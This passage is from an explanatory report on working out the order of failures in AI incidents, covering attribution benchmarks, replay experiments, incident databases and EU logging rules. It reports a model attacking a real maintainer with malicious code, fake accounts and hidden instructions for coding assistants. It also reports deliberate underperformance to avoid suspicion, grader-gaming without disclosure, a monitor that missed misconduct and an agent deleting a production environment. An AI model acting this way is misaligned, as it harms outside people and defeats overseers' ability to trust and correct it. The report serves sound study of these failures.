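- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

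The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's answers that were correct, averaged over tests in which it had access to the right answer to the original task and tests in which it did not.

| Method | Agent, automatically designed teams | Step, automatically designed teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
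| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |

The study's best-known figures come from two different methods. Reading a whole run at once named the right agent 53.5% of the time, while reading it step by step named the right step 14.2% of the time. On the short runs, even the better methods were barely more accurate than random guessing at naming the step. The percentages for Magentic-One imply fewer than 60 failures, so one more correct answer would raise a score by almost two percentage points.

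Combining two of the methods raised accuracy at identifying the step to 12.3% on Magentic-One's logs. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. Step accuracy fell almost to zero in logs of more than 90 steps. Accepting answers within five steps of the correct one raised the all-at-once method's score to 43.1%, but that range covers as many as 11 steps, which is most of the log in the shortest runs.

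The methods did better at finding a pattern across many failures. All three most often attributed failures to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, as did the experts. A developer could reasonably start repairs there without knowing which step went wrong in any one run. But this agreement is modest evidence of skill, because a model that always attributed failures to the web-browsing agent would also have matched the experts.

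### What changed in 2026

GPT-4o is now old, as are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tried. Neither reasoning model consistently did better than GPT-4o. All these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but there is some evidence that the difficulty remains. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes language models as superhuman at observing logs but still prone to confuse correlation with causation when they look for a root cause. This is one engineer's experience rather than a measurement, but he has little reason to understate what his employer's models can do.

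Newer methods use more of a run's structure. *DCFA* (2026) extracts local chains of dependence between steps, somewhat as a why-because graph does for an accident. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores every step for progress and picks the one with the lowest score. That could work well when a mistake does immediate damage, but in the example of the deleted file, the score might not fall until the program crashed, 14 steps after the mistake.

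Researchers have also changed how they label and score failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) averages each result over three runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions the reliability of benchmarks labeled entirely by automated pipelines, and introduces a benchmark in which experts label failures from several perspectives. Allowing several labels seems better for doubtful cases than making everyone agree. In the date example, an analyst could list both mistakes, but a benchmark with one correct answer would mark one of them wrong.

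### Why one rerun proves little

Replay can test a proposed decisive error directly instead of asking people to imagine the correction. It has four steps:

1. Restore the agent to the point just before the suspected error, with the same model, instructions, files and earlier messages.
2. Make two versions that differ in one respect, for example by correcting the suspected error in one of them.
3. Run each version many times.
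4. Compare how often the two versions fail.

The rerun has to be repeated because the same agent can act differently from the same starting point. Suppose an unchanged agent would fail in 60% of runs from the restored point. An engineer corrects the suspected step, reruns the agent once and sees it succeed. Without the correction, it would still have succeeded 40% of the time. Even if the correction lowers the failure rate to 20%, one success is only twice as likely with the correction as without it.

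The table shows how the evidence improves with more runs, assuming that the engineer already knows the 60% figure from many unchanged runs.

| Runs with the correction | Failures seen | Chance of so few failures if the correction did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 5 | 1 | 9% |
| 25 | 5 | Less than 0.01% |

An engineer can also look for the decisive step without inventing a correction, by restarting the unchanged agent from successive points in the original run. If the agent fails in 25% of runs that start just before step 12 and 85% of runs that start just after it, its action at step 12 made failure much more likely. With 25 runs from each of 40 points, this search takes 1,000 runs. The failure rate may instead climb a little at every step, in which case no single step is where the failure began.

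### Replaying an attack at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used replay to investigate its own incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of models' hacking skills. The models had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

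Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In the worst run, it targeted the real maintainer of an unrelated public software project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

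Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests that the model first wrongly concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and then attacked because of that mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When a transcript grows too long for a model to handle, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. Claude Opus 5 simulated the responses to Mythos 5's actions, using information from the original transcripts, so nothing reached the real internet.

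The edits added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people and that the account was out of scope. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to all 16, and ran the model 25 times with each. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

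When the researchers asked Mythos 5 direct questions instead of letting it continue, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But when they let it continue with all 16 clarifications, it still carried on the attack in all 25 runs. After they added a section telling it not to attack and to undo what it had already done to the maintainer, it continued in three of 25 runs.

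The fall from 25 out of 25 runs to three out of 25 is far too large for chance, so the explicit prohibition affected the model's behaviour. The exact rates are less certain. A model that continued 89% of the time would still continue in all 25 runs about one time in 20, and three out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

These results count against the simple version of the hypothesis. If a mistaken belief about the maintainer had caused the attacks, evidence strong enough to change the model's answers should also have reduced the attacks. The model's answers to questions may not reflect what guides it during a task, but in that case they can't show that the belief came first either.

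Järviniemi and colleagues also found evidence for the reverse order. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence probably doesn't explain this. Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during these runs and judged that the evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, towards a link in one, and neither way in six. The attack seems to have encouraged the false belief at least as much as the reverse.

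The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect. Showing that a belief grew stronger during an attack is much easier than showing why the model tended to form it.

### What the replay could not restore

The replay began too late to find the decisive error, because Mythos 5 had already posted a message on the maintainer's project containing hidden instructions for AI agents. The experiment could only show what would make the model stop. To find out what had made it start, someone would have to restore the model to an earlier point, perhaps when it first searched public projects for words related to the exercise.

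The summary also contained the model's own ranked list of next steps, which still included submitting the malicious code. Some of the persistence may therefore come from a general tendency to follow a written plan. Running the model with the clarifications but without the plan would help separate the two explanations.

The original summary had described real people as "personas" and parts of the real world as simulated. The researchers replaced this language in every run, even those without any clarifications, so a likely influence on the model was missing from all of them. The continued attacks show that the model didn't need this language to keep going at that point, but it could still have affected the model's earlier choice of target.

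A model may also behave differently if it recognises that the internet it is using is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for this reason. This is a smaller problem for the main finding, because Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of its runs whether its tool results were simulated.

To find out whether models would start such an attack themselves, the researchers used 100 other simulated hacking tasks, each beginning with a summary of legitimate attempts that had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The July attack therefore fits a regular pattern in Mythos 5, but the rates don't show which step was decisive in that run. The lower rates aren't firm evidence of better behaviour, because the newer Anthropic models suspected much more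 often that they were being tested.

### An agent's reasoning as testimony

An agent's written reasoning, like an engineer's chat messages, is produced as events happen, and it can contain frank admissions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

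But agents often leave out things that matter. In the replays of AISI's incident, models' reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. When the reasoning doesn't mention harm, an investigator can't tell whether the model never considered it or considered it without writing it down.

Højmark and colleagues give figures that come closer to measuring omission. They studied how two training versions of OpenAI's o3 responded to the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. The models wrote about what the grader would reward in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. Even if every transcript that discussed the grader also ended in such an action, at least 7% of transcripts must contain one without mentioning the reason. The true share could be higher, because the models may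 have discussed the grader in some transcripts and then ignored it, or lower, if the researchers mistook some ordinary actions for ones aimed at the grader.

An agent's later explanation is weaker evidence because the question can shape it. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison said yes in situations where they often attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction between answers and behavior was clear in just three. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but identified one in 45% when asked afterwards what the task was for. It may have suspected a test during the task or only thought of one when asked.

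The reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. The researchers listed 15 arguments they considered invalid and checked how often each appeared in Mythos 5's answers. In 90% of the answers, it treated a project file of instructions for Claude as a sign of a staged target, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. In 12%, it took dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it was 2026.

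Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This fits motivated reasoning, but the comparison was slightly uneven because the maintainer was a real person. A model arguing that the maintainer was real could use good evidence, so it had less need for invalid arguments.

An investigator may not even be reading the agent's own reasoning, because some systems show only a summary written by another model. In AISI's simulated replays, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts with summarised reasoning contained what looked like a refusal to continue, as did the original incident transcript. The researchers think that the summarising model had refused to summarise. A reader who didn't know this could wrongly record in the timeline that the agent objected to the attack and then went ahead.

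Automatic monitors that read reasoning can make a similar mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic examined a separate incident involving Mythos 5 and found that its monitor would probably have raised no alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. METR's AI analysts had also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied.

A written reason is good evidence that the agent had produced that idea by a certain step, provided that the text is complete and the agent's own. To find out whether the reason led to the action, investigators have to change the reason and see whether the action changes. AISI did this with its clarifications, and Højmark and colleagues by changing what models believed about their graders.

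### Which trait appeared first in training

An agent's failure may have begun before the run. For example, OpenAI traced its agents' habit of leaving messages back to their training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they can test each one to find out when a trait appeared. If checkpoint 4 lacks the trait and checkpoint 5 has it, the trait arose between them. RAIB used a similar method to date the broken bar at Grayrigg from two passes of a measurement train. If two traits arise between the same two checkpoints, these tests can't show which came first.

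Testing one behavior more than another can also produce a false order. Suppose a checkpoint cheats in 5% of coding tasks and lies in 5% of conversations. A test of 300 coding tasks will almost certainly catch some cheating, while a test of 30 conversations has a 21% chance of catching no lies. A researcher could then report that cheating appeared first, even though both behaviors were equally common.

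Højmark and colleagues tested models for reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They took checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions might not have worked, because a model could disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

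The two copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often they broke it. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Copy believes the grader rewards finishing | Copy believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their response to disagreements between other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing whatever was in the documents.

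The order of events is clear for the growth of reward-seeking but not for its beginning. Beliefs about the grader already affected the model's behavior at the early checkpoint, so reward-seeking had probably started to develop before then. The early figures also call for caution because the model kept its promise more often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew the model's attention to honesty in general.

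The training between the two checkpoints almost certainly caused the change, since nothing else had altered the model. But that training covered many tasks and graders, and the comparison can't show which of them were responsible. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it combined several changes in one update to GPT-4o.

A second experiment isolated one possible cause. Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a copy trained in reward hacking, meaning cheating on tests to get a high score. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. By design, the hacking came before the stronger reward-seeking, and the comparison with the ordinary copy is good evidence that the hacking contributed to it.

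Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that hacking can lead to wider misconduct. In that work and a related study, training models to cheat increased bad behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Again the researchers introduced the cheating themselves, so they knew it came before the increase in bad behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues were also among those who tested inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that what the developers ask for differs less from what they reward. This partly prevented the wider misconduct, which suggests that the harm came partly from learning to get rewards by going against the developers' wishes, not only from practising particular tricks.

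These experiments show that hacking can come first and lead to other bad traits, but not that it did so in o3, where reward-seeking may have come first and encouraged the hacking. To find out, OpenAI could return to an early checkpoint, remove the opportunities to cheat and repeat the training. It would have to do this several times because training also varies by chance, and each run would cost far more than rerunning an agent.

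## What AI incident databases record about sequence

Far too few incidents have been investigated as closely as the Hugging Face attack to show whether one kind of failure regularly leads to another. Public databases hold hundreds or thousands of AI incidents, but they consist mostly of press reports, which seldom give the time of each step in a failure.

### Where the cases come from

The AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began in 2018, takes suggestions from the public through a web form. Editors review them, write a short summary of each incident and attach reports about it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a copy from 10 March 2025 that held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Entry numbers had reached 1,442 by April 2026, but there are probably slightly fewer separate incidents because editors merge duplicates.

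The OECD runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm ("incidents") or could have done so ("hazards"), and summarise each from three articles. The OECD gives two different averages for incidents and hazards combined, about 10 a day and about 30 a day, which would mean roughly 3,700 to 11,000 a year.

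The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, much like the AI Incident Database, collects cases that members of the public submit and editors review. In 2025 Richards and colleagues described both as holding hundreds of incidents, drawn mainly from news and trade media.

The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's cases by type of risk, cause and severity. The tracker collects no cases of its own, so its size depends on that database, and a case that appears in both has been collected only once.

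Relying on the press affects which incidents the databases include. Richards and colleagues warn that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that nearly all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. The number of reports on an incident is also a poor measure of how well it has been confirmed. Richards and colleagues heard from one prolific contributor who stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

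### What the dates refer to

Each entry in the AI Incident Database has a single incident date. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use the date of the harmful event or, for a continuing problem, the date when harm first occurred. If editors can't establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation or, failing that, the date of the first public report. Each attached report has its own publication date. The database has no field for the times of steps within an incident, and notes on the timeline are optional.

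These rules make cases easy to find, but they can put two incidents in the wrong order. Suppose a company's hiring software starts rejecting qualified applicants in March, and a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice in June. The applicants sue in September. If the editors can't establish when the rejections began, they will date the hiring case to September, and it will appear to come after the chatbot's advice. The clock error e for that entry is six months, but a user who sorts the database by date won't see the error.

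Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Dutch families whom officials wrongly accused of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care.

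The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the monitor will probably treat later ones as a separate event. A correction published months afterwards may therefore never reach the original entry. For example, the NTSB changed several details of the Tempe crash between its first account and its last, and a database built this way could easily have kept the original details.

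### The Kiro outage, event by event

Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China in December 2025. Engineers had reportedly been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) collects five reports on the outage: three news articles, a blog post and a reply from Amazon.

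Three of the five reports are articles that retell a Financial Times story. A blog post gives much the same account without naming a source, and the remaining report is Amazon's reply to the story. The five reports therefore contain only two accounts, the newspaper's and Amazon's. The Financial Times story itself is not among the five, perhaps because the database's editors prefer sources without a paywall.

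The table lists every event in the reports that bears on the outage or on Amazon's use of Kiro. "Press" includes the blog post.

| Event | Time given | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon launches Kiro | July 2025 | Press |
| Amazon sets a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week | None | Press |
| A much larger AWS outage occurs, which Amazon blames on a bug in automation software | October 2025 | Press |
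| Another incident involves one of Amazon's AI tools | "Recent months" | Press; Amazon disputes it |
| An engineer has broader permissions than intended | None | Both |
| Engineers let Kiro make changes | December 2025 | Press |
| Kiro comes across a problem | None | Press |
| Kiro decides to delete and recreate the environment it is working on | None | Press |
| Kiro does so without a second person's approval | None | Press |
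| Cost Explorer stops working | December 2025 | Both |
| Engineers discover what Kiro did | None | Press |
| Cost Explorer works again | About 13 hours after it stopped | Press; Amazon says only that the interruption was "brief" |
| Amazon adds safeguards, including compulsory review by a colleague | After the outage | Both |
| The Financial Times publishes its story | About 20 February 2026 | Both |
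| Amazon publishes its reply | The next day | Amazon |

The text of the five reports gives no clock time for any event in the outage. The only clock time it contains is 11:58 a.m. on 21 February 2026, when the news site Engadget added Amazon's statement to its article. The blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), has a section headed "Timeline" that runs from an "initial trigger" to a "resolution". This section only puts the story in its most natural order, although it looks like an extract from an engineer's records.

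The database dates the outage to 15 December 2025, with a note that this is approximate because the press said only "mid-December". The OECD monitor's entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), is dated 20 February 2026, when the story appeared in the press. Sorting the two databases' cases together by date would therefore list the same outage twice, two months apart.

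### What Amazon disputes

In the press account, Kiro brought the service down by choosing to delete and recreate the environment. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. Amazon blames those permissions. It calls the outage "user error" and "not AI", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

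These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. It also acknowledged that AI tools were involved, though it called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The permissions and Kiro's decision probably both pass the counterfactual test. With normal permissions, Kiro would have needed approval to delete a working environment, and a colleague would probably have refused. An engineer working without Kiro but with the same wide permissions would probably have made a smaller change. As in the dispute over the Spanish blackout, each side assumes that the factor the other side blames would have stayed the same.

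Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have caused the same outage, but this doesn't show that anyone would have. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* makes the same objection. A comparison of how often people and AI tools make such mistakes would be better evidence. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gives no figures.

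Amazon's statements about the other incident are harder to reconcile. In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But The Verge quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and its statement to The Decoder mentions safeguards added after "these events". Most likely, there was a second incident that customers did not notice.

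An explanation can also change before outsiders see it. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents about a "trend of incidents" originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that this reference was deleted before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or protected the company, and readers can't tell which from the published reports.

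### Which ordering hypotheses the entry can decide

Four ordering hypotheses suggest themselves to a reader of the Kiro entry:

| Hypothesis | Time order | Causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Wide permissions let Kiro act without approval | Certain | Very likely |
| Kiro's deletion caused the outage | Likely | Likely |
| Pressure to use AI led to the outage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon missed a warning from an earlier incident | Disputed | Unknown |

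The first is the best supported. Kiro could not have used permissions that the engineer did not yet have, so the order is clear without a timestamp. The accounts also agree that the permissions were too broad. But the entry can't show when that mistake was made, which could have been that morning or years earlier.

Cost Explorer may have started failing before Kiro deleted the environment. Gizmodo writes that Kiro found an issue and then decided to delete the environment "that was causing problems". If so, Cost Explorer may already have been faulty, and the deletion may have turned a small failure into a long one. Knowing when Cost Explorer first failed and when Kiro started deleting could rule this out. Amazon presumably has both times, since The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem, but neither is in the entry.

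The reports do not say when Amazon set its 80% goal or why the engineers used Kiro that day, so the third hypothesis remains a guess. The sources relevant to the fourth hypothesis disagree about the other incident. Gizmodo places it before the December outage, while the blog post puts it at "around the same time". Gizmodo attributes it to Kiro, but The Verge attributes it to Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools. Even if it did come first, the hypothesis would still need evidence that a proper response to it would have prevented the December outage.

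### Labels for causes

Editors of the AI Incident Database apply a form of the counterfactual test when they decide whether to admit a case. In their guide for editors, Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Editors apply this test only to the AI system and the final harm, not to each link between failures. Atherton and McGregor also stress that editors do not decide whether every allegation is true, and that an "implicated" system need not be the only cause.

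Other labels can omit that caution. In the Kiro entry, a language model classified the main cause as "AI" using a set of categories from MIT. The label is defined as the main cause presented in the reports, so it fairly describes most of the coverage. But someone who counts incidents by that label will count this one as caused by AI without seeing Amazon's objection. The same set of categories includes a heading called "Timing", but it only distinguishes risks that arise before an AI system's release from those that arise afterwards.

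The OECD monitor goes further in its automatic summary, which attributes at least two outages to Kiro and calls the changes "unauthorized", although the central complaint is that Kiro's permissions allowed them. The summary mentions that Amazon blamed user error, but concludes that the AI system's malfunction directly caused the harm. The monitor also classifies an event as an incident or a hazard based on the majority of the articles about it, so it counts a story several times when several outlets retell it, as they did here.

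The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy is a more careful set of labels. An expert marks a technical cause as "known" if the reports establish it and "potential" if it is only a likely explanation. Researchers can then count the two separately, but a list of causes does not show which came first.

Few incidents have these labels. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 in 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, so at least three-quarters had none. A separate taxonomy of harms covered 214 incidents. The Kiro entry has neither set of labels. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes the human labelling as time-consuming and speculative, which helps explain why the maintainers have turned to language models.

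Models can label every case, but they can't add facts the reports leave out. The MIT AI Risk Repository says its classifier agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, which would mean little if the two experts often disagreed. The AI Incident Database acknowledges that the classifier still mislabels some incidents, though it stores a short reason for each decision so that people can check it.

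Changes to the classifier can also be mistaken for changes in the incidents themselves. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of incidents in the "high risk" category of the EU's AI law, while a later one puts 26% there. New incidents and revisions to the tool may each explain some of the fall. Anyone studying a trend would need to classify all the incidents with the same version.

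### Few official responses

The company that built or ran the system would usually be the best source for the missing steps. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a company's response. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports covering 48 incidents, but only five met the database's definition of an official response. The others included reactions from victims and lawmakers, and remarks companies made to journalists. The five official responses gave too little technical detail for other developers to learn much from them.

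Amazon's reply is unusual because it is an official statement that names a cause. But it gives no times and doesn't describe what Kiro did, so it is far less useful for reconstructing the order of failures than Anthropic's published postmortems about Claude.

Richards and colleagues mention one incident, the Tempe crash, from which researchers could learn much more. Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in a 2022 study of the crash because official investigators had published so much about it. Few AI incidents have had an investigation like that.

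### Why harmful cases cannot show what usually follows

AI incident databases select cases by how they end, so they could not show that one failure usually leads to another even if they recorded every step of every incident with perfect timestamps.

A hypothetical company's AI agents carry out 10,000 tasks in a year. In some of these tasks, the agent has wider permissions than it should. Twenty-five tasks end in an outage, and a database records all 25. The permissions were too wide in 20 of them. These entries don't show whether wide permissions usually lead to outages, or even make them more likely, because all three situations in the table would produce the same 25 entries.

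| | Tasks with wide permissions | Share ending in an outage | Tasks with normal permissions | Share ending in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 1,000 | 2% | 9,000 | 0.06% |
| Situation B | 8,000 | 0.25% | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Situation C | 9,500 | 0.21% | 500 | 1% |

In each of these situations, at least 98% of tasks with wide permissions end without an outage. In situation A, the risk of an outage is much higher when permissions are wide. In situation B, wide permissions make no difference to the risk, and they appear in 80% of outages only because they appear in 80% of all tasks. In situation C, outages are rarer when permissions are wide.

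The company could tell which situation it was in by checking the permissions in 100 randomly chosen ordinary tasks. It would expect to find wide permissions in about 10 in situation A, 80 in B and 95 in C. A database of harmful outcomes has no ordinary tasks to check. Even in situation A, wide permissions might not be the cause, since engineers may grant them mainly for difficult jobs that are risky anyway. To test that, the company would have to repeat the same tasks with only the permissions changed.

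The AI Incident Database includes some near misses, but its rules leave out many of the most useful ones. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, an event counts as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. If Kiro had proposed the same deletion and its normal approval step had blocked it, the database would probably have no entry. Researchers would need such cases to estimate how often the first failure ends harmlessly.

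The database also leaves out failures that did not involve AI, so it can't be used to test Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage. If a person had deleted the same environment by hand, the resulting outage would not be listed. The Kiro outage is itself a borderline case, because the guide recommends listing an outage only if it had serious consequences, and Amazon says no customer asked about this one.

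### What the maintainers want the databases to do

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database describes its aim as a shared memory of what has gone wrong with AI, so that companies stop repeating one another's mistakes. His model was aviation, where investigators have collected and studied accidents for decades, but the maintainers don't present the database as a collection of accident investigations.

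The database can serve that purpose without settling the order of events. A single well-documented case shows that a kind of failure is possible, and several similar cases show that it wasn't isolated. Kornilova and colleagues describe a tool that compares the intended use of a company's AI system with those of systems in past incidents. A company planning to let an agent change its servers could find the Kiro entry this way, even if it used a different agent. They also warn that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk.

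The database is also good at showing where sources disagree. Its summary of the Kiro outage says Kiro "reportedly" deleted part of the environment and includes Amazon's denial, with both sides' reports attached. A researcher who doubts the summary can read those reports, and editors have instructions not to rewrite the text of stored sources.

The aftermath of an incident is often better documented than the events that led to it, because public reactions tend to leave dated documents. Richards and colleagues give the example of fake nude images of pupils that circulated at a high school in New Jersey. The database entry has 21 reports tagged as responses, which let them follow the reactions of parents, the school, the police and lawmakers. But the police had recovered none of the images, which made their origin hard to trace.

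McGregor considers the database's achievements "far from enough". He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but after eight years few do. He thinks companies hold back mainly because a frank written account of how their product caused harm could help someone sue them. Governments can more easily collect reports of security flaws, since those reports are less likely to expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

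He advises companies to record incidents privately and have their lawyers help turn the lessons into engineering requirements. This could stop a company from repeating its own mistakes. But outsiders still couldn't check the company's account of what failed first, and other companies would learn nothing from it.

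## Logs that would let claims about order be tested

Outsiders can check a company's account of what failed first only if the company kept suitable records and someone can compel it to disclose them. EU and US laws now require some of this from AI companies, but the duties already in force mostly concern reports made after an incident, and the EU has postponed its rules on keeping logs.

### European rules on logs and incidents

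Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work as safety parts in medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most of these systems, the Act gives the purpose of the logs, such as spotting risks, but doesn't list the events they must contain. Logs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, however, must give the date and time each use began and ended.

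None of these logging duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. The EU delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

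Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. Article 73 also requires suppliers to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This could matter a great deal for replay, because a hurried repair may destroy the state that someone would need to restore.

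It is less clear when Article 73 will begin to have an effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include the logging articles but not Article 73, which is in a later chapter. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining them are also postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

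General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have been subject to separate rules since August 2025. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies that supply the most capable of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice sets out how they can comply. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the code's third draft, under which signatories report the "chain of events" behind an incident and analyse its root cause.

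This comes closer than the other rules to requiring a causal order, but the draft asks for the chain only "as far as it is reconstructable", so a company that keeps poor logs can comply with a shorter chain. Ezell and colleagues also noted that the EU had not described how to analyse a root cause or what information to use.

### What a date can settle

The European Commission's reporting forms have separate boxes for the dates an incident started, ended and became known. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission did not define these events, so the "end date" could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering harm. It is also unclear how precise the dates must be.

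Dates are enough to put some failures in order. If OpenAI had filled in such a form for the attack on Hugging Face, the discovery of the credentials on 10 July would still come before the first theft of internal data on 11 July. But agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server later on 11 July, so the dates alone would not show that the theft came first. Every event in the Tempe timeline would have the same date, so dates could not put any of them in order.

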